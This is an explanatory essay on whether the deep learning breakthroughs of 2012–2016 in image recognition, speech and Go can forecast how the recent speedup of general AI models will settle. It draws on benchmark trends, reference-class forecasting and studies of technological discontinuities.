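# How far the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012–2016 are a guide to the recent speedup of general AI models

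## The two periods and how progress is measured

Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks with many layers, has had two periods of unusually fast progress. Between 2012 and 2016, it brought sudden gains in image recognition, speech recognition and the board game Go, each measured on its own test. Since 2024, general models have improved faster than before on indices that combine many tests. A general model is a single trained system that can attempt tasks in many fields, like the models behind ChatGPT. Because what followed the earlier period is already known, that period may help predict what will follow the recent one. Whether it is a fair guide depends first on what happened in each period and how progress was measured.

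A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of a thousand possible labels. The network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. A network is called deep if it has more than one layer between its input and its output.

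Training is the search for good weights. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with the next batch, often millions of times, so the network can learn to recognize a cat without anyone writing rules for what a cat looks like.

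Researchers compare the resulting systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score any system has reached by a given date, so a chart of frontier scores leaves out systems that never held the best score.

### Three events between 2012 and 2016

The first event took place in the ImageNet contest, a yearly test of image recognition that began in 2010. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs, each with a label from a list of 1,000 categories. The systems then labelled a separate set of photographs whose true labels the organisers kept hidden. A system had five guesses per photograph and made an error if all five were wrong.

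In 2012 a deep network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, gives its error as 16.4%, or 15.3% for a version trained with extra images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival team. Earlier entrants had mostly designed by hand the visual features their programs looked for. AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), had 60 million weights and learned its features from the photographs.

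In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without training, and the median participant got 19% wrong. The better of two trained annotators in the organisers' study got 5.1% wrong. AlexNet's error rate fell between these two figures, though both come from tiny samples. Its abilities were also narrow. It could choose only among the 1,000 labels, and when it also had to draw a box around the object it named, it failed on about a third of the photographs. Two years later, when the networks in the contest were much better, Russakovsky and colleagues still found categories that every entrant got wrong fairly often, including hooks, water bottles and velvet.

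Speech recognition changed at about the same time. In a speech recogniser of that era, one part scored how well each short slice of audio matched each speech sound, another handled the timing of the sounds, and a third favoured likely sequences of words. Engineers had long used mixtures of bell curves for the sound-matching part. Research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced these mixtures with a deep network and left most of the other parts unchanged.

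*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together the four groups' results. On Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, the deep neural network cut the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the system gets wrong) from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The older method needed 2,000 hours and several passes over the audio to reach 18.6%.

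The gains were uneven, however. The error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5% on broadcast news. On YouTube videos it fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, and fine-tuning and combining models cut it by about another percentage point, which still left nearly half the words wrong. These systems also only transcribed speech, so they could not answer a question they had transcribed.

Go had resisted computers because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game runs to about 150, far too many continuations to search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, presented AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind that used deep networks to shrink the search. Its developers built it in stages:

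1. They trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's next move. It was right 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier attempt.
2. They improved a copy of that network by reinforcement learning, which is training in which a system's attempts receive scores and the better ones become more likely. Here the attempts were games against earlier versions of the network, and the score was a win or a loss.
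3. They had the improved copy play itself, took 30 million positions from those games, and trained another network on them to estimate who would win from any given position.

During a match, AlphaGo explored the moves that the first network rated as plausible. It evaluated the resulting positions partly with the position-rating network and partly by quickly playing games out to the end. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Researchers had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. But its networks took a Go board as input and returned a move or an estimate of the winner, so they could not have labelled a photograph or played chess without new training.

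### From ChatGPT to the reasoning models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and then train further to follow instructions. The same trained network can translate a letter, correct a computer program and answer a question about chemistry. GPT-4, a considerably stronger general model, followed in March 2023.

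In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the o1 series. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares failed attempts at software tasks by o1 and by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although the tasks o1 failed were harder. Newer models still had trouble when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information they needed.

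*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that every model that raised the overall frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked highest when the paper's data ended in mid-November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 arrived just after that date, and the frontier has moved again in 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

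No single benchmark measures all the progress from GPT-4 to the present. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, while at the other end of the scale a good model and an excellent one both score close to 100%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. ImageNet became saturated. By 2017 the winning error rate had fallen to 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers retired the classification contest.

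Separate benchmarks don't form a single trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. A forecaster in 2013 might have extended the speech recognition curve to 2015, but could not have predicted from it that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one answer. It gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues set out the method. They give each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The score that they expect is

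$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as ability increases.

For example, suppose a benchmark has difficulty 2 and slope 3. In the paper's units, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them scores of about 23% and 88%. If a successor to GPT-5 gained another 1.05 in ability, it would score about 99%. The same gain in ability would therefore raise the score by 64 points the first time and 12 the second.

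Abilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, which makes it possible to place even models with no benchmark in common on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers anchored it to an easy benchmark called WinoGrande. They did not use release dates in the estimation, so if the abilities follow a steady trend over time, the method did not impose it. The ECI applies the same method to data that Epoch keeps adding to, but rescales the results, so an ability of 2.65 in the paper is not an ECI of 2.65.

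METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning, that take a person anywhere from a second or two to 30 hours. One 3-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one 8-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

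That yields, for every model, a set of tasks with a human time $t$ and a record of successes and failures. Success becomes rarer as $t$ grows, and the researchers fit another logistic curve to the decline:

$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because a task with $t=h$ gives a probability of one half. The 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks. On the same curve, it would complete about one in seven 8-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model may need much less time or much more.

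On this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Because the range is so wide, researchers plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal distances on that scale are not necessarily equally hard to cover. But the two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so steady gains in ability go with steady doublings in task length.

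### Jumps and speedups

Fast progress can mean either a jump or a speedup, and the two are easy to confuse. A jump is a one-time rise in performance, after which progress may return to its earlier rate. A speedup is a lasting rise in the rate itself, which makes the trend line steeper. In the invented series below, an index gains 10 points a year until something changes in year 4.

| Year | No change | Jump | Speedup |
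|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 130 | 145 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 155 | 160 |
| 6 | 150 | 165 | 180 |
| 7 | 160 | 175 | 200 |

In year 4 the jump looks like the bigger event, and an observer cannot yet tell which of the two has happened. The difference appears in year 5, when the jump series goes back to gaining 10 points while the speedup series gains another 20. By year 7 the speedup series is 25 points ahead. In the borderline case, a higher rate that lasts only one year leaves the same record as a jump.

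A speedup settles when progress becomes steady, at either the old rate or a new one. The speedup in the table settles immediately, at the new rate of 20 points a year. It would not have settled if the yearly gains had kept rising, from 20 points to 30, then 40, and so on.

To look for a change in the rate of progress in the recent period, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a single break, and estimated the date of the break from the data. The best fit puts it in April 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release and five months before the first reasoning models. For comparing trends, the second period therefore starts in 2024, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 belong to the slower trend before it.

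## The argument from earlier speedups

Anyone who uses the years 2012–2016 to forecast what follows the recent speedup relies on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier speedups in AI settled into steady trends.
2. The recent speedup resembles them in the respects that made them settle.
3. So the recent speedup will probably settle too.

The claim about history fails if progress in a field kept accelerating, or if the field had a jump but no speedup that could settle. The claim that the current speedup resembles the earlier ones is harder to establish, because it requires an explanation of why those speedups settled and evidence that the same causes operate now. For example, AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-5 all rely on deep neural networks, but this similarity supports the conclusion only if something about deep neural networks ended the earlier speedups.

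### Three outcomes

The conclusion covers two quite different futures, because a speedup can settle at the old rate or at a new one. The index in the earlier example sped up from 10 points a year to 20. Over the next five years, it would gain 50 points if it returned to the old rate and 100 if it stayed at 20 a year. If it kept accelerating, with yearly gains of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, it would gain 250.

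A forecast that progress will settle rules out continued acceleration, but progress could still return to the old rate or hold steady at a faster one. Only a return to the old rate would mean that the recent pace is temporary.

The forecast also needs a date. No trend can accelerate forever, so the prediction that this one will settle eventually is safe but almost uninformative. It would be true even if the speedup kept accelerating for ten years before becoming steady, and anyone who had planned for a steady pace would have been badly wrong for that decade.

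### Reference-class forecasting

The argument is a case of reference-class forecasting, in which a forecaster estimates the chance of an outcome from how often it occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why people need such a method. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel has what they call singular information, about the author, style and plot, and distributional information, about how novels usually sell. They argued that people give too little weight to distributional information, even when their singular information is scanty and unreliable.

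A builder's schedule shows how the error arises. The building will be ready on time if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely on its own, but ten independent mishaps with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one. As a remedy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long such projects usually take instead of working through the details of the plan.

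Their procedure still uses the details of the case. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the average and spread of its outcomes, and then makes an intuitive estimate for the particular case. The final forecast lies somewhere between that estimate and the class average, depending on how well such estimates predict outcomes. For example, an editor whose impressions of manuscripts have had no connection with sales should forecast average sales for every book, however good it seems. The better an editor's impressions predict sales, the less weight the average should get, down to none if they predict sales perfectly.

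For the recent speedup, the record of earlier speedups is the class average, and whatever is specific to today's models is singular information. We have good reason to distrust forecasters who look only at today's models. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) wrote that decision makers have a strong tendency to consider their problems unique, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that knowing a case closely makes this worse.

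Choosing the class is the difficult part. The publisher could compare the novel with others by the same author, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. A broad class includes many cases, but they may differ too much to be informative. Narrowing it gives closer matches but fewer of them. An AI forecaster has the same problem. The class "technologies that sped up" would contain dozens of cases, while "speedups due to deep learning" contains three, or perhaps only one.

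Kahneman and Tversky noted that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and that directly relevant records are always missing in long-term forecasting. Kahneman later told McKinsey Quarterly that a forecast based on past cases had proved spectacularly accurate for a team he belonged to. He called the accuracy a fluke and claimed only that a properly chosen class of past cases gives a rough idea of the outcome.

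### Which class, and which differences

Much of the later dispute is about what "properly chosen" means. A forecaster with many classes available can pick the one that yields the answer they already favour. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson was one of his main opponents in it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records their long argument on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and their debate in person in 2011. A central question was whether an AI able to redesign itself could become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly.

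Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, compared three reference classes for the Singularity. One blogger had placed it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Hanson had placed it among major changes in the pace of growth. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15. Hanson extrapolated from such figures to a next phase with a doubling time of a week or two. Yudkowsky's own class was the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which anyone who had predicted more of the same would have been wrong. The three classes gave incompatible forecasts, and reference-class forecasting by itself offers no way to choose among them.

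Yudkowsky does accept the method for some problems. Suppose a student always plans to finish homework about ten days early and always finishes about one day early. The best forecast for the next assignment is one day early, even if the student says this time is different, because the same process produces the result each time. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character named Plato reasons that death must lead back to life because sleep leads back to waking. His opponent asks why life should resemble sleep rather than a candle, which does not relight after it burns out. Plato makes a good point in reply, that if pointing to a difference were enough to reject a forecast based on past cases, the manager of every late software project would point to one.

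Hanson denied ever claiming that there was one true analogy. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he described the past changes in growth as a "useful if weak data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate that further evidence can move. He pointed out that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate rose suddenly and stayed up only three times. One more new factor is therefore unlikely to cause another such rise unless there is a particular reason to expect it to. He had also rejected Yudkowsky's demand that past cases be nearly independent and identically distributed, replying in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that useful comparisons require much less.

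Hanson seems right on this last point, but a looser comparison deserves less confidence, and people often forget to lower theirs. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complains that forecasters use the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to support intuition, deference to experts and a general suspicion of anything strange. He still recommends reference classes, but he wants people to reserve the name for large samples of closely similar cases and to call the rest analogy. By that standard the precedent of 2012–2016 is an analogy, because it consists of three events in one branch of computer science within four years.

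Under an old definition that Kokotajlo quotes, past cases must be "similar in relevant respects". The argument about AI speedups concerns how they end, so relevance can have a fairly exact meaning here. A difference between the earlier speedups and the recent one counts only if it bears on the mechanism by which the earlier ones settled. Suppose the student finishes one day early because he never starts until the last week. Having a new laptop for this assignment shouldn't change the forecast, but having a co-author who insists on starting a month ahead should.

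In reference class tennis, the test stops those who expect continued acceleration from simply listing everything new about today's models, and it stops those who expect settling from relying on resemblances that had no part in the earlier settling. A difference that passes the test could also point towards an earlier end to the speedup. The candidate differences are how researchers test systems, how general the models are, how much money and computing power goes into them, and how much AI now helps with AI research. Applying the test requires knowing why the earlier speedups settled. Where nobody knows, differences are hard to dismiss, but the claim of relevant resemblance also lacks support.

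### AI Impacts' study of technological trends

A forecaster who finds three events too few can look at technology in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by the investigation's lead author, gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening and 38 at its end.

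The researchers wanted to compare pyramids with missiles, so they measured every advance in years of earlier progress. If a record rises from $x_0$ to $x_1$ between the dates $t_0$ and $t_1$, and the earlier trend rose by $r$ units a year, the size of the jump is

$$J=\frac{x_1-x_0}{r}-(t_1-t_0)$$

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls this a "discontinuity". A jump of at least 100 years counts as large, and it is also robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

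| Type of jump | Trends with at least one, of 38 | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 88 |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 | 14 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because a single event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten of those events produced the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message.

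Gradual progress underlay some of these jumps. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, Grace explains, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The accumulated gains in speed then showed up in the record all at once.

Her most relevant finding is that sharp changes in the rate of progress usually coincided with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change, and in fourteen of those fifteen a sharp change coincided with a jump. She concluded that a jump has a good chance of coming with a new rate of progress, though she called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If this holds, it is evidence that progress stays faster after a jump rather than returning to its old rate. In one of AI Impacts' examples, the highest known temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current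 without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and from 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Airspeed records had been rising by 16 mph a year, and after 1956 they rose by 129 mph a year. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

However, part of the link between jumps and new rates may come from the way AI Impacts measured them. Suppose a trend rises by 1 unit a year and then, with no leap, begins to rise by 10. If the next record comes two years later, it will be 20 units higher. That is 20 years of progress at the old rate in two years, so it counts as an 18-year jump. The further apart the records are, the more likely a pure speedup is to be counted as a jump. In land speed records, by contrast, the rate of progress changed suddenly and enormously, but the records came so close together that none was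 ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history.

The new rates are also averages, so they can hide acceleration or slowing within the faster period, and they did not always last. Egyptian builders raised the height of the world's tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in roughly a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Growth in the size of British warships kept accelerating for a long time, so a forecaster in 1850 who expected the trend to settle soon would have been early. By the 1860s the curve pointed towards ships of unlimited size within a few years, but the acceleration then stopped. According to Grace, little happened for a while after that, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* of the 1850s.

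These findings don't give a base rate for settling, because the researchers counted jumps and changes of rate but not how the faster periods ended. They also didn't pick trends at random. According to AI Impacts (2019), they gathered about ninety suggestions from social media, personal contacts, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, and the resulting set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. The 32% of trends with a large robust jump is therefore a loose upper bound for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends in the set, chess programs and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

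### From cases to a prior

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the technologies. He guessed that perhaps a third of those 12 would pass as large and robust in a closer study, which gives about 4 technologies in 50, or roughly 10% after generous rounding.

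He also estimated that such jumps took 88 years to arrive on average, excluding the printing press. He counted from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever came later. That is about a 1% chance per year for a technology that has a big jump at all.

Sempere's list is better than a collection of famous cases, but he made every judgement himself, mostly from Wikipedia entries, and he suspected that his interest in jumps would lead him to see too many. A reader who had worked on AI Impacts' study pointed out that an entry as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere inside it is unsurprising even if jumps are rare.

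To get from technology in general to AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a jump from 10% to 30%, and said he had no principled way of doing so. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also starts with a low default chance, then considers arguments that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in most fields, is unlike other technologies. It found those arguments uncompelling, "but not decisively so", and stayed near the default. Studying 50 technologies and 38 trends therefore left open how far a forecaster should adjust for what is special about AI. Both estimates also concern the chance that a jump happens, while a forecaster who already sees a speedup needs the chance that it settles.

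### A worked example

Laplace's rule is a simple way to turn a short record into a probability. If an outcome occurred in $s$ of $n$ past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at

$$P=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule follows from assuming that the cases are independent draws with the same unknown chance, and that every value of that chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the first case. With no cases, it gives 50%.

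As an invented example, suppose AI has had six earlier speedups and five of them settled. The rule gives 6/8, or 75%, for the next one. But the six may have been a single event, the arrival of deep learning, observed in six fields. Then there is only one case, and if it counts as settled, the rule gives 2/3, or about 67%. The estimate falls by only about eight points because the rule's 50% starting point has a large influence on both answers.

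Suppose the forecaster learns something about the recent speedup that is three times as likely if acceleration continues as if the speedup settles. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should divide the odds for settling by three, so odds of 3 to 1 become 1 to 1, and odds of 2 to 1 become 2 to 3.

| Chance of settling | Six separate cases | One case |
|---|---|---|
| From the record alone | 75% | 67% |
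| After the new evidence | 50% | 40% |

In this example, a single piece of evidence moves the forecast about three times as far as having six cases instead of one, which is a reason to be strict about assigning a ratio of three. A difference unrelated to why speedups settle is equally likely under either outcome, so its ratio is one and it doesn't change the forecast. Four differences at three to one each would cut the 75% to under 4% if treated as independent, but if two of them share a cause, the forecaster has counted some of the evidence twice.

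The 75% covers both a return to the old rate and a steady faster rate. Suppose two of the five settled speedups returned to the old rate and three held steady at the faster one. With three possible outcomes, the rule adds one to each count and three to the total, which gives 33% for a return to the old rate, 44% for a steady faster rate and 22% for continued acceleration. Settling is still the likely result, but there is a two-in-three chance that progress does not return to its old rate.

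## Whether the 2012–2016 speedups settled into steady trends

Testing whether the earlier speedups settled into steady trends requires records that continue for some years after each breakthrough. ImageNet has the best record because its contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 with the same scoring rule. Speech recognition and Go have only scattered results. The claim that the speedups settled therefore depends heavily on ImageNet, and even there the answer changes with the scale used to measure progress.

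### ImageNet errors from 2010 to 2017

The table gives the percentage of photographs that each year's winner got wrong with five guesses. The errors up to 2014 come from a chart in *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the slides of the team that won in 2015. The later ones come from ImageNet's official results for 2015, 2016 and 2017. If $e_t$ is the error in year $t$, the fall in the logarithm is $\ln(e_{t-1}/e_t)$. Halving the error always counts as 0.69, whether it goes from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

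| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Fall in logarithm | Photographs per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.56 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.63 | 28.0 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 33.4 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.28 | 44.4 |

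The table uses AlexNet's error rate of 16.4% from the official ImageNet (2012) results, not the 15.3% of the version trained with extra images, because the other winners in the table also used only the supplied images. Using 15.3% would make the 2012 fall in the logarithm of the error rate 0.52 instead of 0.45, but the largest fall in percentage points would still be in 2012 and the largest fall in the logarithm would still be in 2015.

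Measured in percentage points, the series looks like a jump in 2012 followed by three years of good gains, and by 2016 the yearly gain was under one point. Measured in logarithms, the gain in 2012, AlexNet's year, ranks only third. Progress sped up in 2014 and again in 2015, when the winner made 47% fewer errors than the previous year's winner. It then slowed sharply, with 16% fewer errors in 2016 and 25% fewer in 2017.

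At the end of 2015, the logarithms of the error rates showed no sign of settling into a steady trend. If errors had kept falling by 47% a year, the 2017 winner would have been wrong on 1.0% of the photographs, less than half its actual error rate.

Percentage points are a poor scale for the later years, because a system with an error of 3.6% cannot improve by another five points. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, but so does counting the number of photographs per error. By that measure, the gain in 2017 was 11, the second largest in the series after the 13 of 2015. Progress on that scale slowed for one year, 2016, and then recovered strongly.

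On the logarithmic scale, errors fell by about 9% in 2011, by an average of 39% a year from 2012 to 2015, and by an average of 21% a year in 2016 and 2017. If progress was settling into a steady trend, the new rate was slower than during the speedup but faster than before it. However, the old rate comes from a single year's change and the new one from two quite different years. The organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), give the last two falls as 16.7% and 23.3%, which match the rounded errors on their chart. By either calculation, two annual changes are too few to establish a steady trend.

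The random choice of test photographs cannot explain the slowdown, because with 100,000 photographs an error rate near 3% would vary by only about 0.05 percentage points. But the yearly scores also depend on which teams entered and what they had ready each summer, and the scores are not corrected for that.

The series stops there because ImageNet (2017) announced that year's contest as the last, but researchers kept using the photographs as a benchmark. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) described the improvements since then as gradual and noted that three of the newest leading methods used extra training data. AI Impacts also found slower progress up to 2020 than earlier. Both relied on charts of accuracy, though, where gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

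### AlexNet's lead over the earlier trend

Judging whether progress returned to its old rate requires an estimate of that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* made one to express AlexNet's jump in years of earlier progress. Between 2010 and 2011, the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in one year. At the earlier pace that would have taken 3.9 years, so the jump is about 3 years. The same calculation gives 4 years using the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years using its reciprocal, the number of photographs per error. All three are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

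These figures are uncertain because only two contests came before AlexNet. Many different curves can pass through two points, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". It assumed a straight line for simplicity.

The 2012 runner-up still used hand-designed features, and its error of 26.2% was slightly worse than the winning error of 2011. If it counts as a third data point on the old trend, the older methods had improved by only about one percentage point a year since 2010. AlexNet beat the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points, or nearly ten years of progress at that pace. On a logarithmic scale, the lead is about twelve years, which is enough to pass AI Impacts' threshold.

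This alternative also has a weakness, because the organisers changed some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the older methods may have improved on a task that was getting harder. Any estimate between 3 and 12 years is defensible, and a forecaster cannot confidently say whether the pace of 2016 and 2017 was above the old trend.

### Speech, translation, text and games

Sarah Constantin reviewed AI's progress field by field in 2017 on her blog, srconstantin. She first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%. She judged ImageNet progress from 2010 to 2016 to be roughly linear on the logarithm of the error, with a break in 2012. "Roughly linear" overstates how steady the progress was, since the logarithm fell less than a third as much in 2016 as in 2015.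 In a follow-up post, she plotted six more image benchmarks the same way and found upward trends in all but possibly one.

Constantin found that speech recognition had improved rapidly before deep learning, but that progress on conversational speech had levelled off with error rates still well above 10%. Deep networks ended that plateau around 2011. On Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 18.5% with early deep networks to 6.3% with a Microsoft system in 2016. The average fall was 19% a year counting from 2011, or 24% counting from 2012.

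So progress in speech continued after the first jump. But two endpoints don't show whether it was steady in between, and they aren't a controlled comparison, because a team trying to set a record can use whatever training data it has. Constantin described accuracy as improving linearly and thought the results published by Nuance, a dictation software company, might be exponential. Either description would fit a faster trend that had not yet slowed by 2016.

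The evidence from machine translation is less clear. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how much their words and phrases overlap with those of a reference translation. Between 2008 and 2012, the top scores in one contest fell from 0.48 to about 0.40 for Arabic to English and rose from 0.30 to 0.32 for Chinese to English. In 2016 Google introduced a neural system that scored 0.40 for English to French and 0.26 for English to German. These language pairs differ from the contest's, so the scores can't establish that there was a jump, but human raters strongly preferred the new system to Google's old one.

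On other language tasks, Constantin found no gain from deep learning beyond the existing trend. Accuracy on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, had risen roughly in a straight line without deep learning. The first neural networks for choosing sentences that answer a question, in 2014, did little better than the best systems of 2013.

That finding soon went out of date. On SQuAD, a test in which a system finds the answer to a question in a passage of text, AI Index recorded that scores rose from 67 out of 100 in August 2016 to 95 in May 2019. The gap to a perfect score roughly halved each year, faster than ImageNet errors fell during their speedup. A harder set of language tests, SuperGLUE, appeared in May 2019, and within five months a Google model came within about a point of the human score. Progress in language sped up while progress on ImageNet was slowing,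 so one field settling into a steady trend did not mean that AI as a whole had.

Constantin measured progress in games with Elo ratings, which express the difference in strength between two players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The best chess programs had gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate for years. She saw one break in that trend, in 2008, which coincided with a jump in hardware and involved no deep learning. A deep-learning chess program from 2015 was only about as strong as the leading programs of the late 1990s.

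In Go, AlphaGo was far stronger than earlier programs such as Crazy Stone and Pachi, which explored possible games without deep networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 review by Grace that found that chess, Go and several other fields had improved mostly in small steps, along fairly smooth curves. AlphaGo looks like a jump above that trend, but it used much more hardware and data than its predecessors. Constantin reports that Miles Brundage, another analyst of AI progress, did not find the result very surprising given those resources.

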